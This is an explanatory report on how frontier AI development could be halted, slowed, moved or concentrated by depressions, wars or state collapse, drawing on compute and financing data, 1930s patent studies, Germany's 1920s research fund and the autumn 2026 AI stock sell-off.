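# Frontier AI development under severe economic or societal disruption

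## What frontier AI development needs and what could interrupt it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The models are very large programs that learn from text, code and images during training. Once trained, they can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks with little help. Frontier developers are the few organisations, most of them companies in the United States and China, that can train a model at or near the highest capability of the day.

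Frontier AI development happens in data centres, which are warehouses full of specialised chips. The chips come through a long international supply chain, and a growing share of the money comes from lenders and investors. A severe disruption here means a depression, a major war or the collapse of a state that damages finance, supply or public order for a year or more. It might stop the work, or only slow it, move it elsewhere or leave it to fewer actors.

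### Four outcomes

A halt means that nobody trains a model better than the best existing one for as long as the disruption lasts, so a single developer that keeps improving on that model is enough to prevent one. In a slowdown, better models still arrive, but later than they would have on the earlier trend. Development moves when it continues in another country or under another kind of owner, for instance when a defence ministry takes over a company's data centres and staff. Concentration means that the few largest actors come to control a larger share of frontier development.

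One shock can produce several of these effects. Suppose a crash bankrupts two American developers and a third takes over their chips. Development would be more concentrated, but its pace may hardly change, and it could even quicken because one laboratory would have the computing power of three. If a war ended all AI work in one country while a rival continued, development would halt in that country but at most slow down worldwide.

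### The present scale

Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, is expensive. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) planned up to $828 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here largely data centres and chips. Without SpaceX, the total is about $740 billion. The other four companies spent $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz (2026).

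Those four are hyperscalers, companies that own very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that they and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match a given collection of chips. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a total that had tripled within the year. Growth is still fast but has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023.

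The largest data centre by power is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity for computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the ranking is less certain than the order of magnitude. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the most computing power, because it draws slightly less electricity but does more computation per watt.

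Five American developers had by far the most compute at the end of 2025. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nearly all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company's |
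| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models. They have much less hardware than their US counterparts. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of global compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) lists three Chinese sites among the top 60. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

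The gap in model capability is narrower. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human input. So losing American data centres would remove most of the world's compute but not the knowledge of how to build a strong model.

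### Five inputs

Frontier AI development needs chips, electricity, money, skilled people, and a working legal and physical order. These inputs differ in how many suppliers they have and in how long a developer can go without them.

Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* lists Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the other suppliers in Epoch AI's sales data. Google's TPU has become a serious alternative. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom, which produces the TPU, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. There are almost no alternatives further up the supply chain. TSMC, whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan, makes chips for most of these designers, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies much of the factory equipment,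 which takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Epoch AI has estimated how long a developer must wait for each kind of addition.

| Addition | Estimated wait |
|---|---|
| Renting chips from a cloud company | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
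| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

These figures apply to a buyer with cash in peacetime, and determined builders have beaten them. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

If new chips ran short, AI developers would have to rely on those already in data centres, and sources disagree about how long these would last. Fortune (2026) compares buying AI chips to restocking a supermarket, which suggests frequent replacement, while Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects five to six years of use. Evidence on hardware failures supports the longer estimate. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, cites an academic cluster whose operators replaced 0.36% of their A100 chips a year and 0.82% of their newer H100s. The H100 rate rests on about two failed cards in five months, so it deserves little weight alone. Data from the older Titan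 supercomputer also support the longer estimate. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reports that over 95% of the chips in its best-cooled part were still working after three years, and that between 60% and 90% of chips survived six years, depending on their position.

Other parts of a cluster also fail. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM saw hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which needed repair by the vendor. Without spare parts and technicians, the installed base would shrink much faster than the chip figures suggest.

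Another objection is that old chips become uneconomic well before they wear out, because newer ones do far more work per unit of electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* makes this argument and cites H100 rents, which fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025. Epoch AI found that chip rental prices then rose about 30% in early 2026. More importantly, the objection depends on newer chips remaining available. If a disruption cut them off, the old ones would be the best available, and their owners would have good reason to keep them running.

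A data centre that loses power stops when its batteries and generators run out, and it cannot store enough electricity to last through a long shortage. Developers get electricity from regional grids and increasingly from plants on site, so there are many suppliers overall but often only one or two for a given building. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the US Department of Energy projects 6.7–12% by 2028, according to figures collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). The number of sites protects the field as a whole. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 of them, which together hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute, so a regional blackout would severely disrupt some developers but have little effect on the world's total AI compute.

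The money for frontier AI development comes from customers, the hyperscalers' other businesses, lenders and investors. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and the infrastructure around it in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Few organisations can cover bills like that for long without new funds. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that even among the five big spenders, four had negative free cash flow in the same quarter, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. A developer can go longer without new funds if it owns its chips, because it can stop buying more and pay only for power, repairs and wages, whereas a developer that rents chips must keep paying rent every month.

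There is less data on skilled people than on the other inputs. Universities train them slowly, and developers poach them from each other. Epoch AI recounts that in 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire and offered them enormous pay packages, when Meta already owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute. A few operators could probably keep an existing model running for a long time, but training a better one takes people who have done it before. AI systems now do part of this research, which may loosen the constraint, but people still have to decide what to build and notice when a training run has gone wrong.

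The legal and physical order is easy to overlook because it seldom fails in the countries that matter here. It includes courts that enforce contracts, banks that settle payments, customs offices that let parts through, and police who protect data centres from looters. A state supplies most of it, and each place has only one state. Frontier AI depends on it heavily because the companies that use data centres often don't own them. Oracle owns the data centre that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a direct competitor, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. If nobody could enforce those contracts, whoever physically controlled a data centre would decide who trained models there. Private guards and generators can replace some public services for weeks or months, but not courts.

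### Three kinds of shock

A financial shock first cuts the funding for new chips and data centres, while existing chips, the power grid and the courts keep working. Companies that rent computing capacity are the most exposed. On 30 October 2026, worry over AI spending helped take more than $1 trillion off the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies, but no data centre had to shut down as a result. A long depression would be more disruptive because unpaid rent and layoffs would follow.

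A military conflict disrupts the supply of chips first, and this can affect data centres far from the fighting, because most of them are on a different continent from the chip factories. Electricity is next, wherever missiles or cyberattacks hit the grid. Funding may not fall as it would in a depression, because governments at war borrow and spend on whatever they think will help them win, which could include AI.

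An institutional shock, in which a state loses the ability to pay its staff or enforce its rules, disrupts law and physical security. Skilled people are likely to leave soon after, since they can move and data centres can't. The collapse of a small state would have little effect on frontier AI unless that state made chips or chipmaking equipment, but a collapse in the United States would have a large effect because most of the hardware is there.

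Real crises interrupt several of these inputs at once. A war that cut off chip supplies would make technology shares fall sharply the same day, and a state that ran out of money would soon be short of police. The order in which the inputs fail still matters, because some reserves last much longer than others. Chips already installed last for years, cash for perhaps a few quarters, and backup power for hours or days.

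### Why the cost of the work matters

Deep cuts would damage frontier AI training more than a field like mathematics. If mathematics lost nine tenths of its budget, a good deal of it would survive, because each person can carry on with paper, a few books and somebody to talk to. A tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is roughly what the company had in the middle of 2024. Better methods would get more out of that compute now, but a developer reduced to that level would probably fall behind any rival that had kept its hardware. A severe disruption would then push some developers out of frontier work altogether instead of shrinking all of them a little, which would tend to concentrate it in fewer companies.

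A developer's chips also remain usable if it fails. They can go to a creditor, a competitor or a government, and the work can resume under new management. A field that needs only pen and paper has little equipment to seize or bomb. AI development depends on data centres, which Epoch AI finds partly from commercial satellite images, and an air force could do the same.

Useful AI research could still survive on budgets far too small for frontier development. By Epoch AI's figures, a training run the size of the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model of late 2024, needs only about a thousand H100s for two months, and a cloud company will rent those out for less than $30 million. Frontier development can also continue to advance without ever-rising budgets. Epoch AI points out that the stock of chips would keep growing for years under flat spending, and companies can train new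 models even on a fixed amount of compute.

Frontier development could also draw on compute now used for other purposes. The five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though Epoch calls that estimate tentative. A rich company or a determined state could take over part of the rest. OpenAI devoted about half of its compute in 2025 to serving users. In an emergency, it could shift some of that to research, though it would lose revenue from those users.

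## What economic depressions did to research

Research costs money before it earns any. An established firm can fund it from profits on existing products, but an inventor or a young company usually needs lenders or investors. In a depression, lenders and investors lose money and become more cautious, so the projects that depend on them tend to stop first. Firms with their own cash can continue, and they can hire the people whose projects have ended. Total research may then fall only modestly while large firms do much more of it.

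The best evidence of how depressions affect research comes from the United States in the 1930s. Almost a third of the country's banks suspended business during the Great Depression, and output fell by about a quarter. Until then, most American patents had come from independent inventors, who worked outside companies. They seldom borrowed from banks and instead used their savings or raised money from wealthy people nearby, much as start-ups now turn to angel investors. Established firms paid for much of their research from earnings and could also sell shares or bonds.

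### The decline of the independent inventor

*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) tracks independent inventors through more than a century of US patents. They filed 227,000 patents in the 1920s and 133,000 in the 1930s, while firms' patents rose from 156,000 to 172,000. Total patenting fell by about a fifth.

The Depression was not necessarily responsible for those totals, because technology was becoming more complex and expensive, which favoured firms anyway. To separate the two causes, Babina and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in places that a shock hit hard and subtracts the change in places that it hit less. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new national patent rule, cancels out.

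The biggest centres of invention give a rough idea of how this works. In the seven largest that had bank suspensions, independent patenting fell by an average of 35% between the 1920s and the 1930s. In the seven largest without bank distress, it fell by less than 10%. The difference, at least 25 percentage points, is a crude estimate of the damage that went with the banking crisis. Fourteen counties could differ in many other ways, so the main analysis covers counties across the country and estimates this equation:

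ln(patents) = county effect + state-and-decade effect + β × (bank suspension × after 1929) + controls + error

The term in brackets equals 1 from 1930 onwards for counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933, and 0 otherwise. The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, and the state-and-decade effect controls for anything that changed across a whole state. β measures how much more patenting fell in counties with a bank suspension than in other counties of the same state. The estimate is valid only if patenting in the two groups would have followed similar paths without the Depression. Nobody can test that directly, but independent patenting in the two groups had moved together since 1900 and diverged suddenly in 1930–34.

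| Who filed the patents | Change in harder-hit counties relative to others |
|---|---|
| Independent inventors | 13% lower |
| New firms | 3.4% lower |
| Small established firms | No measurable change |
| Large established firms | 6.4% higher |

A "large" firm here is one that had at least three patents in the previous decade, which is a low threshold. Babina and colleagues checked this label against a list of big companies and found that the two mostly matched.

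Many of the independent inventors moved to firms rather than giving up. Babina and colleagues matched patents to census records and followed people who patented independently in the 1920s and were still patenting in the 1930s. Those who lived in places with more bank distress were more likely to be patenting for a firm in the 1930s, but no more likely to have left the area. Independent patenting fell most among young and inexperienced inventors, and large firms' patenting rose most among the same groups.

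The work that disappeared was mostly of lower quality, judging by later citations. In Chicago, which had the highest bank failure rate of any American city, total patenting fell by 29% in the 1930s, but patents from that decade received 34% more citations than those from the 1920s. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and they leave out inventions that nobody had the money to finish.

The gap in independent patenting between harder-hit counties and the rest persisted for 70 years. Independent invention was already declining before the Depression, but Babina and colleagues argue that the crisis sped up the decline by breaking up local networks of inventors and backers that were hard to rebuild. By the time credit recovered, firms had taken over much of the work.

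### Why finance mattered more than weak demand

A depression also leaves inventors with fewer customers, so the fall in patents could reflect weak demand instead. Babina and colleagues tested this by replacing bank suspensions with other measures of local hardship. Falling land prices, which reduced the wealth of potential backers, also predicted a fall in independent patenting, but unemployment and falling retail sales did not.

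Geography supports the same conclusion. Inventors could sell or license patents regionally or nationally, but their backers were mostly local. Babina and colleagues collected prospectuses from 1919–24 for about a hundred young technology firms and found that 66% of the early investors whose homes they could identify lived in the same city as the company. Even when banks lent inventors nothing, they introduced them to rich bank customers who might invest. A collapse of local banking would therefore hurt even an inventor whose buyers lived elsewhere. If weak local demand had been the main problem, established firms in the same counties might also have cut their patenting, but overall they did not.

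San Mateo County, California, is a suggestive exception to the national decline. Bank of America had a large presence there, the county largely escaped the shortage of capital, and its independent patenting rose by 21% during the 1930s. *Crisis Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports similar results using a measure of hardship based on swings in commodity prices, which local inventors could hardly have caused.

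None of this rules out weak demand as a cause. The unemployment figures date from 1937, so they are a poor measure of how bad things were in 1933, the worst point of the slump. Large firms may also have been better at surviving a shortage of customers, not just a shortage of credit. Finance was probably the main cause of the extra decline in harder-hit counties, but the evidence doesn't show exactly how much of it was due to finance.

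### Research firms that needed outside money

Corporate research was still vulnerable if the company depended on outside money. *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?* (Nanda and Nicholas, 2014) examined 2,064 American firms with research laboratories, which together filed more than 140,000 patents between 1920 and 1938. Patenting by privately held firms fell by 27% relative to publicly traded firms. But private firms may also have lost more customers, so Nanda and Nicholas put more weight on comparisons among publicly traded firms. These firms sold nationwide and faced similar demand within each industry, but still relied on local banks for part of their finance.

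Bank failures could tie up a large manufacturer's cash. Chrysler's net cash fell by about $10 million in the year to March 1933, and about $6.5 million of the drop was money stuck in closed or restricted banks. A firm in that position may cut research even if it never borrowed to fund the research, because it needs its remaining cash for wages and suppliers.

Across all publicly traded firms, an increase of one standard deviation in local bank distress (a typical difference between counties) was associated with 7% fewer patents. The difference was 19% in industries that relied heavily on external finance, and there was no statistically significant effect in other industries. Nanda and Nicholas found the same pattern when they compared firms in the same county and year, so other local problems are unlikely to explain it.

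The firms that needed outside money also changed what they worked on. Their patents became less original and influenced a narrower range of later inventions, which suggests that managers dropped risky projects in favour of small improvements. The fall in research staff was less clear than the fall in patents, so counting staff would understate the damage.

This study is in some tension with the one by Babina and colleagues, who found that large firms in harder-hit counties patented more. Differences in method and timing help to explain this. Nanda and Nicholas included only firms with research laboratories, and they measured how severe the bank failures were, not just whether a county had any. The harm they measured was greatest in the early 1930s and had faded by the end of the decade, while Babina and colleagues averaged over the 1930s and 1940s. A large firm's patenting could therefore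 have suffered at first and still been higher on average over the two decades.

American research as a whole held up partly because the banking crisis was uneven. About 46% of the firms were in counties with above-average distress, but only 13% were also in capital-intensive industries. The rest either had healthier local banks or needed banks less.

### A technologically productive decade

The economist Alexander Field has made the strongest claim for progress during the Depression. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) measured total factor productivity, which compares output with a combined measure of labour and capital. If a country produces 2% more with the same workers, buildings and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 2%. Economists often treat this growth as a rough measure of technical and organisational progress.

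Slumps distort measures of productivity because factories stand half idle. Field therefore compared 1929 with 1941, when the economy was fairly close to full employment. Productivity in the private economy outside farming grew by 2.31% a year between those years, compared with 2.02% in the 1920s and 1.29% from 1941 to 1948. War production had already begun by 1941, but Field argues that the government had by then spent only 2.5% of what it would spend on the military between 1941 and 1945, too little for lessons from arms factories to have spread through the economy.

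The exact rates of productivity growth remain uncertain. *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026) estimates almost 3% a year for 1929–41. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) presents a new dataset to replace the one behind the 2003 figures, and finds that productivity grew more slowly between 1899 and 1941 than economists had thought.

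American industry employed 6,274 people in research and development in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940. Companies founded an average of 73 research laboratories a year between 1929 and 1936, up from 66 a year in the decade before. DuPont spent more than $1 million on synthetic fibres between 1931 and 1934. By 1937, 40% of its sales came from products that had not existed before 1929.

But much of the productivity growth came from elsewhere. Factories had mostly switched to electric motors in the 1920s, and Field also credits the final stage of that switch, along with public spending on roads, bridges, airports and dams. *Technological Change and U.S. Productivity Growth in the Interwar Years* (Field, 2006) reports that productivity in manufacturing grew only half as fast during the Depression as in the 1920s, and that transport, utilities and distribution made up the difference. The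 railways improved by reorganising their operations while their stock of equipment shrank. A country can become more productive by making better use of inventions it already has.

Field's account of a decade that was productive overall is therefore compatible with the patent studies. Independent inventors lost their backers, which was disastrous for many of them, and some capital-intensive firms cut back for several years. But firms with cash expanded their laboratories, hired some of the inventors who could no longer work alone, and kept enough research going to benefit the whole economy.

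### Germany's emergency research fund

After the First World War, inflation destroyed the value of German research budgets, and few rich firms were ready to take over the work. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran many leading institutes, could no longer live on the interest from its endowment. University budgets had not risen since 1913. According to *The origins of the Notgemeinschaft*, a history by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, academies, universities and scientific societies responded in October 1920 by founding the Notgemeinschaft der deutschen Wissenschaft, or Emergency Association of German Science. The chemist Fritz Haber was the driving force. Industry gave less than the founders had hoped, and the central government provided most of the money, as the DFG's *The Reichstag and the Notgemeinschaft in the Founding Years of the 1920s* records.

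The fund concentrated on small things that researchers could not do without. Its first priority was foreign journals, because the number of international titles in German libraries had fallen from 3,000 before the war to 250. The DFG's *The early years* describes how the fund swapped German periodicals for about 600 foreign ones in the financial year 1922/23. It circulated journals donated by the Rockefeller Foundation among groups of about five university towns, each of which kept a copy for two months and then passed it on. The fund also bought laboratory supplies and paid for fellowships.

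Even this modest programme nearly failed. The Notgemeinschaft began 1923 with 4.4 billion marks and ran out by August. The government added 900 billion, which was gone by October. According to the DFG's *The inflation of 1923*, the fund survived on a credit of 500,000 gold marks, worth roughly $120,000 at the pre-war exchange rate. It had to speed up its reviews because a grant could lose most of its value between approval and payment, and its president began approving some extra payments on the spot.

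German physics remained strong. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach carried out an experiment that ended up supporting quantum theory. Physics World's *German hyperinflation, and what it has to do with a Nobel prize* recounts that Stern had designed it to disprove the theory. A few years later, physicists in Germany did much of the work that created modern quantum mechanics. There is little evidence that the Notgemeinschaft deserves credit for this. The humanities received 57% of its fellowship funding in 1922/23, and the natural sciences gained a larger share only from the mid-1920s. The fund probably helped to preserve the conditions for inexpensive research. Theoretical physicists needed salaries, journals and colleagues, which an emergency fund could help to supply even when the currency was collapsing.

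### Evidence from more recent crises

Banks have become less important to American companies since the 1930s. According to Nanda and Nicholas, banks supplied about 25% of credit to non-financial corporations in the decade after the Second World War and 9% between 2005 and 2012. Even so, several studies they cite found that companies cut investment sharply when bank credit became scarce in the 2008 financial crisis.

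Established firms did not always protect research in that crisis either. Babina and colleagues cite Duval, Hong and Timmer (2020) and Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend (2021) as evidence that large shocks can reduce productivity and innovation at some established firms. The second study covers innovative workers whose household wealth fell in the recession that began in 2007. An employer's cash reserves do not protect its staff from such losses. AI researchers could be similarly exposed, since many hold shares in their employer.

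Fewer people were also willing to work for start-ups during the Covid-19 crisis, according to research cited by Babina and colleagues. That shock was short and governments spent heavily to contain it, so a long depression might push more people towards safer employers.

### Which findings apply to frontier AI

The 13% fall in independent patenting should not be used as a forecast for AI, because the shift from lone inventors to firms is already complete in frontier AI development. Filippo Mezzanotti, who co-wrote the study, similarly warns in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?* (2022) that the trends of the 1930s are not a "recipe" for the next crisis.

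The mechanism still applies to new developers. A start-up that hopes to train a frontier model needs investors for years before it has much revenue, and its founders may have little money of their own. If those investors withdrew, its researchers would probably look for jobs at Google or Meta, as young inventors once went to large manufacturers. Existing models would be unaffected, but fewer companies could challenge the leaders later.

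For the present frontier developers, Nanda and Nicholas provide the closer comparison, because they studied companies that already had laboratories and asked which of them needed outside money. They sorted industries with a standard measure:

dependence on external finance = (capital expenditure − cash flow from operations) ÷ capital expenditure

A company that invests $100 billion and earns $80 billion from its operations scores 0.2, because it must find a fifth of its investment elsewhere. The score is positive whenever free cash flow is negative, as it recently was at most of the biggest AI spenders. By this measure, even some very rich companies were relying on reserves or outside money. Most of them could fund their own investment again by building fewer data centres, but developers that rent their chips don't have that option.

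American research came through the banking crisis of the 1930s because it was spread across more than 2,000 firms in different counties and industries, and most of them avoided the worst combination of failed banks and heavy capital needs. Frontier AI has only a few developers, all with heavy capital needs, and those that raise money from outside do so in the same national and international markets. A crash in those markets could hit several of them at once. Total frontier work could therefore fall more sharply than patenting did in the 1930s, unless the richest companies or a government stepped in.

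Field's evidence on research staff is encouraging but applies less well to AI. In the 1930s a company could enlarge its laboratory mainly by hiring chemists and engineers, when few other employers were recruiting. An AI developer that hired every researcher its failed rivals had laid off would still need computing power for their experiments, though it might get some cheaply from those rivals. The railways raised productivity with less equipment by organising it better. AI developers under pressure would have a similar reason to look for training methods that use less compute, and their customers could keep finding new uses for existing models. Measured productivity might then rise quickly even if the best models improved more slowly than before.

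An emergency fund like Germany's Notgemeinschaft could preserve cheaper kinds of AI research, such as mathematical theory, but not frontier development. The gold credit that rescued the Notgemeinschaft would be worth a few million dollars today, while Anthropic's compute costs billions of dollars a quarter.

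## What a financial crash would do to today's AI developers

Frontier developers differ in how much they rely on outside money, as American companies did during the Depression. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that earn large profits from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have funded their growth with investors' money. A crash would probably hurt OpenAI and Anthropic first, but how soon would depend on which source of funding stopped.

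### How money reaches a developer

Customers are the most direct source of income. People pay for subscriptions, and companies pay according to how much they use a model. In a crash, this income may stop growing or shrink as customers cut spending, but it rarely disappears within weeks.

Some developers can also draw on a parent company's profits. Until 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of their capital expenditure with the cash they generated, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. That spending is now on course to exceed the cash they generate, so even these companies need outside money to keep building at the present rate.

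AI developers can raise money by selling shares. They never have to repay the buyers, which makes this the safest money to hold in a crisis. But investors pay less for new shares when prices are falling, and may refuse to buy at all.

Bonds are loans that a company sells to investors and repays after a fixed number of years. Eufinger and Sakasai found in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (2026) that hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, over three times the average of the previous five years. The Bank of England expects the total to exceed $305 billion in 2026, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that chipmakers, data-centre operators and hyperscalers together are borrowing more than the British government.

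Leases are harder to see. An investment firm and a hyperscaler set up a separate company, which borrows money to build a data centre. The hyperscaler promises to rent it for years, and the lenders rely on that promise. Under US accounting rules, the lease goes on the hyperscaler's balance sheet only when the data centre comes into use. Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture of this kind. The venture, 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, kept all the debt off Meta's books, according to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

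Chipmakers also finance their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although none of that money came from users of AI. If a crash then forces the chipmaker to stop investing, it also loses the sales that its investments were funding.

A crash would probably interrupt these sources in roughly the following order.

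| Source of money | Who relies on it most | Likely course in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to small cloud companies | CoreWeave, Nebius and the developers that rent from them | Stops early |
| Chipmaker finance | Small cloud companies and some developers | Shrinks early |
| New share sales | OpenAI, Anthropic | Stops early for weak companies, later for strong ones |
| Hyperscaler bonds and leases | Amazon, Meta, Oracle and others | Gets more expensive before it stops |
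| Payments from customers | All developers | Weakens over months or years |
| Profits from a parent's other businesses | Google DeepMind, Meta | Lasts longest |

### The market fall of autumn 2026

AI companies had a partial test of this order in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. Interest rates had been rising since late summer, which made borrowing harder for the small cloud companies known as neoclouds. Worry about the cost of AI then set off the first large fall on 30 October.

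The midterm elections on 3 November gave investors another reason to sell. Voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one, as Mollman reported in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (2026). The Democrats, who were generally more sceptical of data centres than the Republicans, won both houses of Congress. Texas elected a governor who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

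| Date in 2026 | What happened to share prices |
|---|---|
| 30 October | The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, and the Nasdaq 100 lost about $2.3 trillion |
| 16–20 November | The Nasdaq Composite fell 10%, its worst week since 2020, and its members lost over $4 trillion |
| End of November | The Nasdaq Composite had risen 8.23% over six sessions but was still down 3.8% for the month |
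| 4 December | The Nasdaq Composite fell another 2.4% |

Prices were very unstable between these dates. CoreWeave's shares jumped 24.7% in a single day during the rebound that Choe described in *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (2026). The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026) tracks the index's late recovery, which was incomplete.

Interest rates and a crisis at Nvidia contributed to the fall in mid-November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned, and its shares fell 23% that week, even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. The board reinstated him on 23 November. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) argues that one company's troubles cannot explain such a broad fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was near 5%, so investors could earn a good return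 without risking their money on AI.

The losses mostly fit the order in the table. On 5 November AMD fell 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and Nvidia 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell between 2% and 4%, as Stanciuc reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). By then CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since the October record. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default rose to its highest level ever. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some neocloud projects, and Nvidia later promised to be "disciplined and selective" in supporting its customers.

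Anthropic, however, first sold shares to the public in the worst week of the market's fall. The price of $83 a share was above the range it had proposed and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering and more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, while the main American indexes sank to seven-month lows, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors were evidently still willing to fund a leading developer, at least while they expected prices to recover. But the European Central Bank warned that a wave of large listings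 could be a sign of late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

OpenAI became investors' main worry in early December. It ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. On 4 December, shares in Oracle, which owns data centres that OpenAI uses, fell to their lowest price in more than three years (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite closed that day about 12% below its October record. Most shares outside technology rose (AP, *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street*, 2026). After two months, the fall was far short of a depression and still mainly hurt AI companies and their shareholders.

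### What central banks fear

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warned that circular finance makes the real demand for AI hard to judge, and that share prices depend on very ambitious profit expectations.

The central banks' estimates of AI companies' obligations are similar in size but cover different obligations and companies. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of commitments that do not appear on balance sheets, at eight companies including Nvidia and Anthropic. The Bank of England's estimate was also just over $4 trillion, but it included ordinary debt and covered six companies, among them SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. The US Federal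 Reserve found more than $3 trillion of hidden commitments at seven companies. None of these figures is a forecast of losses. A commitment to rent a data centre becomes a problem only if the tenant can no longer afford it or no longer needs it.

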